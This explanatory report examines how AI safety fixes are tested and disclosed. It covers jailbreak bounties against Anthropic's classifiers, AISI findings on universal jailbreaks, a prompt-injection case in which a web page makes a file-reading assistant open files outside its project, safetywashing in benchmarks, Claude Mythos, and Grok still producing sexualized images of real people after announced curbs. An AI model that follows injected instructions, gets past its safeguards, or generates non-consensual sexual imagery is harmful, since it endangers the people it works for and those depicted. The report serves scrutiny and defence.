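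The evidence that the new system is harder to break is promising but thin. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on it, made 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average. If the new system were no better and weaknesses turned up at random, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The tests of the two systems also differed in their questions, payments and underlying models. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the new system during these tests, but experts outside the bounty program had found some in the system with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort.

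An average refusal rate can also hide which users are wrongly refused most often. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary conversations. In the 2026 experiments, the low-compute check flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did. A rate of 0.05% across all users could still be a nuisance for a chemist, so developers should report refusals separately for the people most likely to have legitimate questions about a sensitive subject.

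### What outside testers found

AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and the research group FAR.AI tested versions of the new classifiers. Outside testing helps partly because the testers use their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that this can show whether a developer's safety conclusions hold up under a different kind of test.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, though in some cases this was becoming harder. The expert effort needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded both models as failures and missed this improvement.

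A model that is well protected against misuse in one subject may be poorly protected in another. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies reported that breaking a model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A company that advertised the five hours as the overall strength of its safeguards would mislead its customers. Davies also found that more capable models were only weakly more resistant to jailbreaks, and attributed the gains in resistance to deliberate engineering.

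Experts can also reduce the effort their attacks take. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Estimates of how long a safeguard will hold therefore go out of date, sometimes quickly.

All these tests measure whether a model gives forbidden answers, not whether anybody gets hurt. AISI points out that a model's answer may be wrong, or too technical for a beginner to use. A safeguard that blocks 95% of harmful answers might prevent more than 95% of the harm if an attacker needs a long series of correct answers, or less if the information is easy to find elsewhere.

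Even so, the classifiers are a real fix for a limited problem. Anthropic compared the model with and without them, measured the effect on ordinary users, and let outsiders attack them. The classifiers make it much harder to extract detailed help with certain weapons, but they were not designed to stop a model from blackmailing an engineer.

### AISI's five steps

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out a procedure for testing safeguards against misuse. It asks developers to:

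1. state what the safeguards must prevent, who might attack them and what the developer is assuming;
2. list the safeguards, including those that block harmful answers, those that keep dangerous users out and those that keep the others working over time;
3. gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders collect or review some of it;
4. plan regular retests, since new jailbreaks will appear;
5. decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and explain why.

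The first step, writing down a testable claim, makes the other steps harder to fake. A test can disprove "A person without scientific training cannot get detailed answers to most of these questions," but not "We take biological risks seriously." A developer who writes the claim down before testing also can't quietly replace it with an easier one afterward. The reviewer of the file-reading assistant wrote down an invariant before trying any attacks for the same reason.

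Anthropic's work on its classifiers follows much of this procedure. The 2025 paper defines the attack the classifiers were meant to prevent, and the 2026 paper begins with new tests of the earlier system and reports the failures. Both papers state who did the testing and roughly how long it took.

Following the five steps does not guarantee good evidence, because a developer could complete all of them with a weak red team and a fixed set of old jailbreaks. AISI recommends sharing the final justification with outsiders for criticism and publishing a version with sensitive details removed. Doing so would give reviewers a chance to notice weak testing.

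The last and hardest step is deciding how much protection is enough, because no test result shows that by itself. A safeguard that takes an expert 30 hours to break might deter a curious teenager but not a well-funded group, and it stops neither once the expert posts the jailbreak online. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* works through an example of how to build test results into a safety case. A developer who does this has to say which attackers the safeguard is meant to stop, how much time they are likely to have and how quickly the company would notice and block a jailbreak that became public.

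## When is a company's safety claim safetywashing?

A company's safety claim is safetywashing when the work behind it is not mainly a safety advance. To defend the claim, the company has to show that its work made a particular harm less likely. The evidence differed in two disputes from 2026. Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model because of what attackers might do with it, and later figures largely supported its account of the model's abilities. X announced that its chatbot Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes, but reporters still got sexualized pictures from Grok in most of their attempts.

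### From greenwashing to safetywashing

Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safetywashing" in *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. One reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018. It is modeled on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Scholl's example of greenwashing is the oil company Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and reportedly spends far more on advertising it than on maintaining it.

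Scholl's only AI example was an unnamed new company that planned to train models to operate every kind of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the company's argument, the project would gather information about what people want and make it easier for AI systems to do it. Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, but had read only the company's website and not spoken to anyone there.

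*Beware safety washing* (2023) broadened the accusation to things that any AI company might do. A company could choose the approach to safety that suited its business, or use "safety" to mean politeness and lack of bias when its critics were worried about disasters. It could also publicize a safety team that had little power. One reader went further and accused Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft of "existential safety washing", because their safety teams had calmed people who feared that AI could cause human extinction. These were arguments about incentives, and nobody had measured whether the teams' work reduced risk.

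Scholl conceded that greenwashing often does some good. A hotel sign asking guests to reuse their towels probably saves water, even if the hotel mainly wants to cut its laundry bill. Similarly, a company's safety claim can be self-serving and still be true.

### Three accusations with one name

Critics use "safetywashing" for three complaints. One is that a company has relabeled an improvement in ability as an improvement in safety. For instance, a company might credit its safety research for a drop in factual mistakes that came from making the model larger. To check this, a reviewer needs to know how an equally capable model would have performed without that research.

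Another complaint is that a company publicizes minor safety work to draw attention away from a larger risk. Testing the work does not settle this, because even good work can be used as a distraction. For example, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has concentrated on possible future catastrophes at the expense of harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The reader who complained of "existential safety washing" had nearly the opposite worry, that companies were not taking catastrophe seriously enough. Whether a company is distracting people from the larger risk therefore depends partly on which risk the critic considers larger.

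The last complaint is that a company has announced a fix without showing that it works. This complaint is the easiest to investigate, because someone can try to cause the harm again.

### Testing the tests

Companies often support their safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether these benchmarks measure safety or simply give higher scores to more capable models. It used 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.

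They first put the ability results in a grid, with one row per model and one column per test. They rescaled each column to have the same average and spread, so that a test with a wide range of scores would not dominate. They then looked for the weighted sum of the 12 results that separated the models as much as possible. Statisticians call this set of weights the first principal component, or PC1:

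```
capabilities score of model i = (B · PC1)_i
                              = w1 × B(i,1) + w2 × B(i,2) + ... + w12 × B(i,12)

capabilities correlation = Spearman correlation, across models, between
                           the capabilities score and the safety score

B(i,j) = rescaled result of model i on ability test j
w1 ... w12 = the weights in PC1
```

This single score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' ability results. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, while a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

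A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, here of models by capability and by safety. It is 100% if the two orders match and −100% if one is the exact reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. In the table, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with ability |
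|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral rules | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreak prompts found in the wild | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
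| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely tracked model ability. A company could raise its scores on these just by training a larger model, then present the result as safety progress. This would not work with WMDP, because more capable models know more about dangerous subjects and so score worse.

The paper accuses Google DeepMind of this kind of mistake. The BBQ benchmark tests for bias with questions about people from different groups. In one part, the text does not contain the answer, so a model that picks somebody is relying on a stereotype. In the other part, the text contains the answer, which makes it closer to a reading test, and results on it had a 76.8% correlation with ability. BBQ includes the second part for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

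The way a result is calculated can also mix ability with safety. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure, which helps people know when to rely on it. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence, the formula reduces to:

```
Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

p = share of answers that are right
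c = confidence the model states
```

A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24. Another model that is right 95% of the time and reports 80% confidence is underconfident by 15 percentage points, yet it gets a much better score of 0.07 because the second half of the formula rewards accuracy. In the experiment, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When the researchers used only the calibration part, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

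These percentages are mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones. New training methods can also change how closely benchmark scores follow ability, so Ren and colleagues recommended rechecking benchmarks regularly. Their method is still useful to anyone with enough models and results.

### When ability does make people safer

Scores on a benchmark can closely track models' general ability and still measure something that protects people. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are dangerous together is safer with a model that knows the answer. If a new model gives half as many dangerous answers, the user benefits whether the improvement came from a safety team or from a larger training budget.

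A high correlation also does not prove that safety work contributed nothing. The companies that can afford to train the most capable models may also spend the most on making them safe. Their models would then do well on both capability and safety tests, even if the safety work produced the safety results. Ren and colleagues partly address this by including base models, which have not had the later training that turns a model into a helpful chatbot. TruthfulQA's correlation was still 69.7% among those models, so later safety training cannot fully explain it.

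The defense supports a claim such as "our new model gives fewer dangerous medical answers", but not "our safety research made the model better", which requires comparing the same model with and without the research. Anthropic made such a comparison when it gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of ethical training. Ren and colleagues doubt that companies and researchers will stick to this practice voluntarily. For instance, early studies corrected for general ability when testing whether image-recognition programs could cope with blurred or damaged pictures, but later studies moved away from doing so.

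The defense also does not show that the new model is safer overall. The extra knowledge that helps with medicines may help someone make a weapon, as the WMDP results suggest. A company that reports only the help with medicines is selecting evidence in its own favor.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post that accompanied the paper, urges safety researchers to focus on problems that making models larger will not solve. This is sensible advice for deciding how to spend a research budget. But a problem that would eventually disappear can still be worth fixing, because it may harm people using today's models before better ones arrive.

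### What 210 benchmarks leave out

A low correlation with ability does not make a benchmark good, since a test that gave models random scores would also have a low correlation. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) took a different approach and reviewed the design of 210 safety benchmarks.

They found that 170 of these benchmarks, or 81%, tested only for known problems, using prompts or triggers chosen in advance. Another 33 searched for new examples of expected problems, and only two looked for unforeseen behavior. The review also found that 143 benchmarks relied on single exchanges, although people often have long conversations with chatbots, and agents may work through many steps.

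Most of the benchmarks (166) mainly reported the share of answers that passed or failed, which counts a rude reply and usable instructions for a weapon as equal failures. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between more and less serious harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for how they made that distinction.

A failure rate is also a poor guide to harm unless the reader knows how often people make dangerous requests. Suppose two chatbots have the same benchmark score because each answers 1% of such requests. If one in 1,000 messages to the first chatbot is dangerous, it will give ten harmful answers per million messages. If only one in 10,000 messages to the second is dangerous, it will give one per million. Yu and colleagues made a similar calculation and found that systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in risk.

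They conclude that good scores can create a false sense of security. That is a fair warning about how people use benchmarks, but a narrow test is not safetywashing if the company describes the result narrowly. "The model refused 98% of these 500 prompts" may be accurate and useful, whereas "the model is 98% safe" is not. Benchmarks could help prevent this confusion by stating which risks they cover, but only 72 of the 210 did so clearly.

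Companies have commercial reasons to prefer the broader claim. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 critical studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* and noted that benchmark results are central to how companies market new models. Yu and colleagues propose severity scales but worry that companies could adopt them as "compliance theater".

### Was restricting Claude Mythos a safety measure?

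In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead of releasing the model to the public, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which about 50 partner organizations used Mythos to look for flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising how powerful the product is. The AI Now Institute reproduces two opposing reactions from the press to Anthropic's claims about Mythos, a model the company withheld. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, said the claims "appear to be substantial" and did not consider them security theater. Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had neither compared Mythos with existing automated tools nor reported its false alarm rate. Khlaaf added that withholding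 the model helped the company's image while preventing outside experts from checking its claims.

The security writer Bruce Schneier shared the concern about false alarms. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on his blog Schneier on Security, acknowledges that Anthropic's contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases. But that figure covers only reviewed cases, and a model that finds hundreds of real flaws is much less useful if it also reports thousands that don't exist.

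Anthropic answered much of this objection in May. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 to be real, a false-alarm rate of 9.4%, and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic does not explain how it chose which findings to check, so the rate may not apply to the rest.

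Later evidence was less favorable. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public list of reported flaws about five months into the project. Of the flaws that could be compared, Anthropic's model had rated 91.5% as high or critical, but the software's maintainers had rated only 51.3% that severely. The list contained 2,736 entries, of which maintainers had fixed 202 and Anthropic had withdrawn 245.

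Garrity thought the large number of withdrawals cast doubt on Anthropic's claim at that point that 91.4% of the checked findings were real. It isn't yet clear whether they do. The withdrawals made up 9% of the list, about the share we would expect from Anthropic's rate if every withdrawal was a false alarm and every other entry was real. But most of those other entries were still awaiting a fix. Among the cases with a recorded outcome, withdrawals outnumbered fixes, though withdrawing a bad report may be quicker than repairing a real flaw. The true rate will be clearer when maintainers have dealt with the rest. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, and still considers AI tools valuable for finding them.

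Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. A bigger search could explain part of the difference. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* argues that the ability to find such flaws was not new, since Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding over 500. On one security benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos scored 83.1%.

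The security company AISLE found that eight cheaper models all recognized one of the flaws Mythos had discovered when given detailed hints about where to look and what to look for. Only one fully identified a second, subtler flaw. When another company, Semgrep, gave older models the right files without such hints, none of them found either flaw. The models in AISLE's test therefore owed much of their success to the hints, and Mythos seemed to have an advantage in searching unaided.

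There is less evidence on the existing automated security tools Khlaaf had asked about. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* compares Mythos with conventional scanners after more than 500 hours of testing. Tenable, which sells security software, attributes the best results to a combination of the model, custom software around it, background information and expert supervision. A buyer would still need to see how many real flaws each tool found in the same code, and how many false alarms it raised.

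These figures show what Mythos can do, but they don't show how many attacks Anthropic prevented by restricting it. Finding flaws protects users only once the flaws are fixed, and by late May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the low number of patches "weird" and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had reasonably explained that many reports were recent, maintainers were overloaded, and publishing the details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. But withholding details also makes it harder for outsiders to scrutinize the company, and Garrity later found that Anthropic's own totals did not match. Its dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the main list showed 202.

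Anthropic had said it would release models of this kind once it had stronger safeguards. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the company released Fable, a version of Mythos with safety guardrails, about two months after restricting the original. This fits the stated reason for the delay, although a company that wanted publicity could have followed the same schedule.

Khlaaf was right that outsiders could not properly check the claims in April. Since then, enough evidence has appeared to support Ajder's view that the claims had substance. The restriction was a plausible precaution, though its effect is unmeasured, and the evidence does not justify calling it safetywashing.

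### Did X's restrictions on Grok work?

In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualized versions of photos of real people. They could do this publicly on Musk's social network X by asking Grok's account to edit a picture. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images that Grok generated and X spread at 23,000 or more.

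On January 14, X announced that it had taken technical measures. X's safety team, quoted by DW, said these would stop the Grok account from allowing "editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The restriction applied to everyone, including paying customers. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

X's wording was narrower than some headlines suggested. The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) gives the impression that Grok could no longer undress people in images at all. But X's worldwide promise covered only the Grok account on X, and people could also use Grok as a separate chatbot. The next day, the Washington Times (2026) noted that, according to several reports, even the promised restriction was not yet working.

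Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The six men and three women, in the United States and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and invented stories in which the subjects had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the report at length, gives these results:

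| Dates | Requests | Sexualized images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. One reporter said a colleague had been abused as a child and definitely did not consent, and Grok still produced the pictures.

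The first round took place as X was introducing the changes, so a delay might explain some of those images, but it cannot explain the ones from the second round two weeks later. The share fell between the rounds, but if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The safeguards may also have worked less often than the table suggests. Grok failed to produce a sexualized image in 24 cases across both rounds, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of them. In others, it gave no answer, showed an error message or drew somebody else.

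The test was small, and the reporters deliberately wrote provocative requests, so it cannot show how often ordinary users got such images. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts. They also did not test Grok before the announcement, so the results cannot show how much the restrictions helped. But they sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. xAI therefore could not argue that refusing such requests was beyond current technology.

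Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing the same flood of sexualized images. This was a benefit, because pictures posted in public can humiliate someone in front of a large audience. But like the first Langflow patch, the fix closed the route causing the most trouble and left another open. Reuters asked whether anything had changed between its two rounds, but neither X nor xAI answered. xAI repeatedly replied to Reuters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies".

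In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated material still on the Grok platform. This was a moderation failure, but it is weaker evidence about the January restrictions, since a platform can still host old pictures after it stops making new ones.

Regulators have been slower than reporters. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26 and had announced no outcome by early December. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, was still issuing updates on its own Grok investigation in October. Vergnolle examined X's three published risk assessments for a forthcoming study and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

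X's announcement was safetywashing to the extent that it led people to believe Grok had stopped making these images. Its narrower claim about the public account was at least partly true. X could have shown the difference by sending the same requests to the account and the chatbot, before and after the change, and publishing how many each refused.

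## What must a disclosure contain for outsiders to judge a fix?

For outsiders to judge a fix, its developer must disclose what harm it addresses, how often that harm occurred before and after the change, who did the testing, what the fix makes worse for ordinary users, and what risk remains. No format in common use requires all five. The European Union's code of practice comes closest, but the full reports go to regulators and the public sees a summary at most.

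### Six formats compared

A security advisory warns users about a flaw and usually names the version that fixes it. Many advisories have a matching CVE record, an entry in an international catalog that gives the flaw a unique number and lists the affected versions. A system card, also called a model card or model report, is a developer's description of a new model and its safety tests. The EU and California have added reporting duties for the most advanced models. The table's rows for pull requests, advisories and system cards describe usual practice, which varies a lot.

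| Format | Harm named | Result before and after | Who tested | Cost to normal use | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request description | Usually | Sometimes, as a test | Often unstated | Rarely | Rarely |
| Advisory with CVE record | Yes | Rarely | Credits the finder, seldom the tester of the fix | Rarely | Sometimes |
| System card | Yes | Sometimes | Usually | Sometimes, as a refusal rate | In general terms |
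| Safety case | Yes, in the main claim | If the argument needs it | In the evidence | Not necessarily | Yes, if done properly |
| EU model report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| California transparency report | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Summary of results only | Extent of outsiders' involvement | Not required | Not required separately |

A gap matters less when readers can fill it themselves. Anyone can download an open-source project and run it with and without a patch, so a brief description is enough if it includes the right commands. For the path check in the file-reading assistant, a contributor could write:

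```
Harm:       a web page can make read_file open files outside "project"
Before:     4 of 4 test requests opened a secret file
After:      0 of 4 (commands attached)
Tested by:  the author only
Cost:       shortcuts to shared documents stop working
Remaining:  search_files has the same flaw and still needs a fix
```

A maintainer could repeat the four requests in minutes and would know where to look next. Labeling the patch as AI-written would not provide any of this information.

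Most people read an advisory only to decide whether to install an update. A list of affected versions is enough for that, but it doesn't show whether the update removes the root cause. For example, an advisory could truthfully have recommended the first Langflow patch to everyone without showing whether it removed the root cause. Programmers can look for a surviving flaw by comparing the old and new code, which is much harder when the vendor keeps the code private.

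Readers of a system card can usually send prompts to the released model but not to the version without safeguards, so they have to trust the developer's "before" figure.

### What one system card entry let readers check

OpenAI's April 2025 report on its o3 model includes a score on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model looks for mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, designed the test. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%, so a reader might have concluded that o3 was no better at this kind of work.

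*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) explains why that conclusion was doubtful. OpenAI had used a version of the benchmark in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends a much harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may not have been able to show any further improvement.

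| Part of the entry | What readers could check | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Its name and the organization that designed it | That OpenAI's early set of questions, slightly different from the final one, was adequate |
| The answer format | OpenAI stated that it used single answers | That this format could still separate the two models |
| The scores | SecureBio could test both models itself | The 59% figures |
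| How OpenAI prompted the model | Only part of the method | That o3 was doing its best |

SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI was not hiding the harder version. OpenAI had also disclosed the answer format, which let other people work out what had gone wrong. The entry concerns a dangerous ability, but the same problem could affect a report about a fix. If a developer changed the answer format when it added a safeguard, readers could not tell which change had moved the score.

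### STREAM, a minimum standard for reports

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, the test's design and grading, how testers drew out the model's abilities, the results, a comparison with people, and the developer's interpretation. For each criterion, a report earns partial credit by meeting a minimum and full credit by giving more detail.

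One criterion is whether the disclosure states which safeguards were active during the test. A model that refuses to answer a question about a virus can get the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. If a company tests only the model that refuses, the low score reveals little about what the model could do for someone with a jailbreak. Another criterion is whether the disclosure states which results would rule a danger in or out, because having to state this makes it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result.

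Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who all helped write STREAM, applied it to the reports on o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three discussed the differences. They also invited the companies to object. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so fewer than 28 apply to any one test.

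The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report reached at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. A report combining the best entry for each criterion from all three would have met 16 of 23 at least partly, including eight in full. None of the companies gave an example question, a full account of how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or specific results that would have overturned its conclusions.

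The omissions made the results hard to interpret. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for experts, the model outscored them on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. One of those comparisons was skewed in the model's favor because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without publishing an example, so readers could not tell whether the questions called for simple facts or careful planning.

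These three reports came out before STREAM and are now well over a year old. The researchers chose them for their unusual detail, so they are evidence of what the better reports left out in early 2025. Current reports may be better or worse.

McCaslin and colleagues make clear that STREAM covers how tests are reported, not how good they are. A company could meet every criterion with a full account of a poor test. The first version also leaves out red-teaming, so it does not cover adaptive attacks, which provide the best evidence about a safeguard. STREAM would be a good model for a safeguards checklist that also includes the refusal rate for legitimate users.

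Model documentation is so inconsistent that relevant facts can be hard to find. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined the documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. They then scored 50 models with an automated system that gave extra weight to safety. The leading companies scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The largest gaps included tests for deception and child safety. The score measures whether information is present, so a developer could raise it by adding a section with weak evidence.

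EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards for Model Developers* describes a newer format, a public collection that puts each developer's published results into the same structure and marks whatever the developer left out. The project treats an omission as "a claim deliberately not made", which is sometimes unfair because people also forget things. Still, readers need to see the gap whatever its cause.

### How a safety case works

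A safety case must explain why a model's results show that it is safe enough to release. A system card can list dozens of results without giving that explanation. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and several AI companies now include them in their safety policies.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe its parts. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings. Evidence is the data that supports a claim, and an argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough. A defeater is a reason the argument could fail. One of their invented examples concerns how quickly a developer could respond if criminals used its AI for a new type of cyberattack. In outline:

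```
Claim:     the developer will detect the attack and take the AI
           offline within 7 days
Argument:  detection, review and shutdown take at most 7 days in total,
           if nothing delays one step after another
Evidence:  a successful test of the shutdown procedure
Defeater:  staff may not follow the procedure under pressure
```

The condition about delays is easy to overlook, but stating it in the disclosure lets critics challenge it with specific cases, such as a holiday weekend between the review and the shutdown.

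A defeater can undermine the claim, the evidence or the connection between them. Records of a real shutdown that took nine days would contradict the claim. Proof that somebody had misread the clock during the test would discredit the evidence. If the staff had known about the test a week in advance, the recorded time could be accurate but still a poor guide to an emergency.

Evidence should also change a reader's mind. One way to measure this is:

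```
weight of evidence = P(C | E) − P(C)

P(C)     = confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence
P(C | E) = confidence in the claim after seeing it
```

A test might raise reviewers' confidence that a shutdown will work only from 90% to 91%. A thick file of such tests may look impressive but add very little. Further evidence adds most when reviewers would not expect to see it if the claim were false, so they learn more from testing a new kind of attack than from repeating an old one.

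### How confident can a reader be?

Doubts add up quickly when a conclusion depends on many parts. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent:

```
confidence in the fragment = c^7

c = 0.95     gives 0.70
c = 0.993    gives 0.95
```

To be 95% confident in the fragment, a reader would need 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components. Adding up the 0.7% doubt in each component gives almost the same answer. A complete safety case has many more components, and Barrett and colleagues thought developers would struggle to reach such high confidence, especially about future events. The requirement would be lower if several independent arguments supported the same claim, since one could fail without invalidating the others.

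It is also unclear where the individual percentages should come from. Barrett and colleagues tried using a panel of language models in place of human experts, partly because other people could repeat the procedure. But a repeatable estimate can still be wrong, and the models may share a blind spot. The paper cites interviews with 19 safety professionals, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence unfavorably and one viewed it favorably. The developers of the paper's method recommend using its totals only to compare arguments or find weak points. If a company announces that it is "95% confident" in a safeguard, it therefore helps to ask which component the company trusts least.

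### The criticism that safety cases are written to persuade

The company that writes a safety case usually wants to release the product. It chooses the claims and evidence, and it can keep revising the argument until it sounds convincing. Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He argues that the format has bad "epistemic effects", meaning it harms people's judgment, and that developers should focus on gathering evidence.

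They reply that in older industries, gathering evidence is the main work of a safety case and continues from the first design until the system is retired. Engineers keep a hazard log, a running list of dangers and what the team has done about each. This is a good answer if the log exists, because a dated entry from early in development is harder to tailor to the conclusion than an essay written the week before release. But the company still decides what to record, so Greenblatt's worry remains if outsiders can't see the log.

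Feakins and colleagues also criticize the published template that Barrett and colleagues expanded for their example. The template supported the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" with evidence, but gave no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Barrett and colleagues added intermediate steps and conceded that the result was still incomplete. A more modest claim, such as a limit on the probability of losses above a stated amount, would be easier to defend and more useful to someone deciding whether to accept the risk.

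One proposed remedy is to have reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that British defense authorities have already considered and rejected risk cases, which their inventors intended to replace safety cases. Barrett and colleagues recommend hiring outsiders to look for flaws in the safety case itself. This brings in opposing arguments without requiring a second document, but readers benefit only if the company publishes the objections and its answers.

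No system is free of risk, so a good safety case also explains why the developer stopped reducing it. British regulators use the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company accept a remaining risk if the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Outsiders can dispute that judgment only if they know both the remaining risk and the cost of reducing it.

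### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act sets legal duties for developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. The Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

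Companies that sign the safety chapter must send a report on each of their most advanced models to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They must compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers draw out its full abilities. They must also describe the limitations of their safeguards and what would invalidate their reasons for considering the risks acceptable. For each relevant test, they must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so they can't choose only flattering ones.

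After a serious incident, the company must give the AI Office a root cause analysis that includes any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The analysis could expose a fragile fix, because the company has to explain the failure as well as announce the fix.

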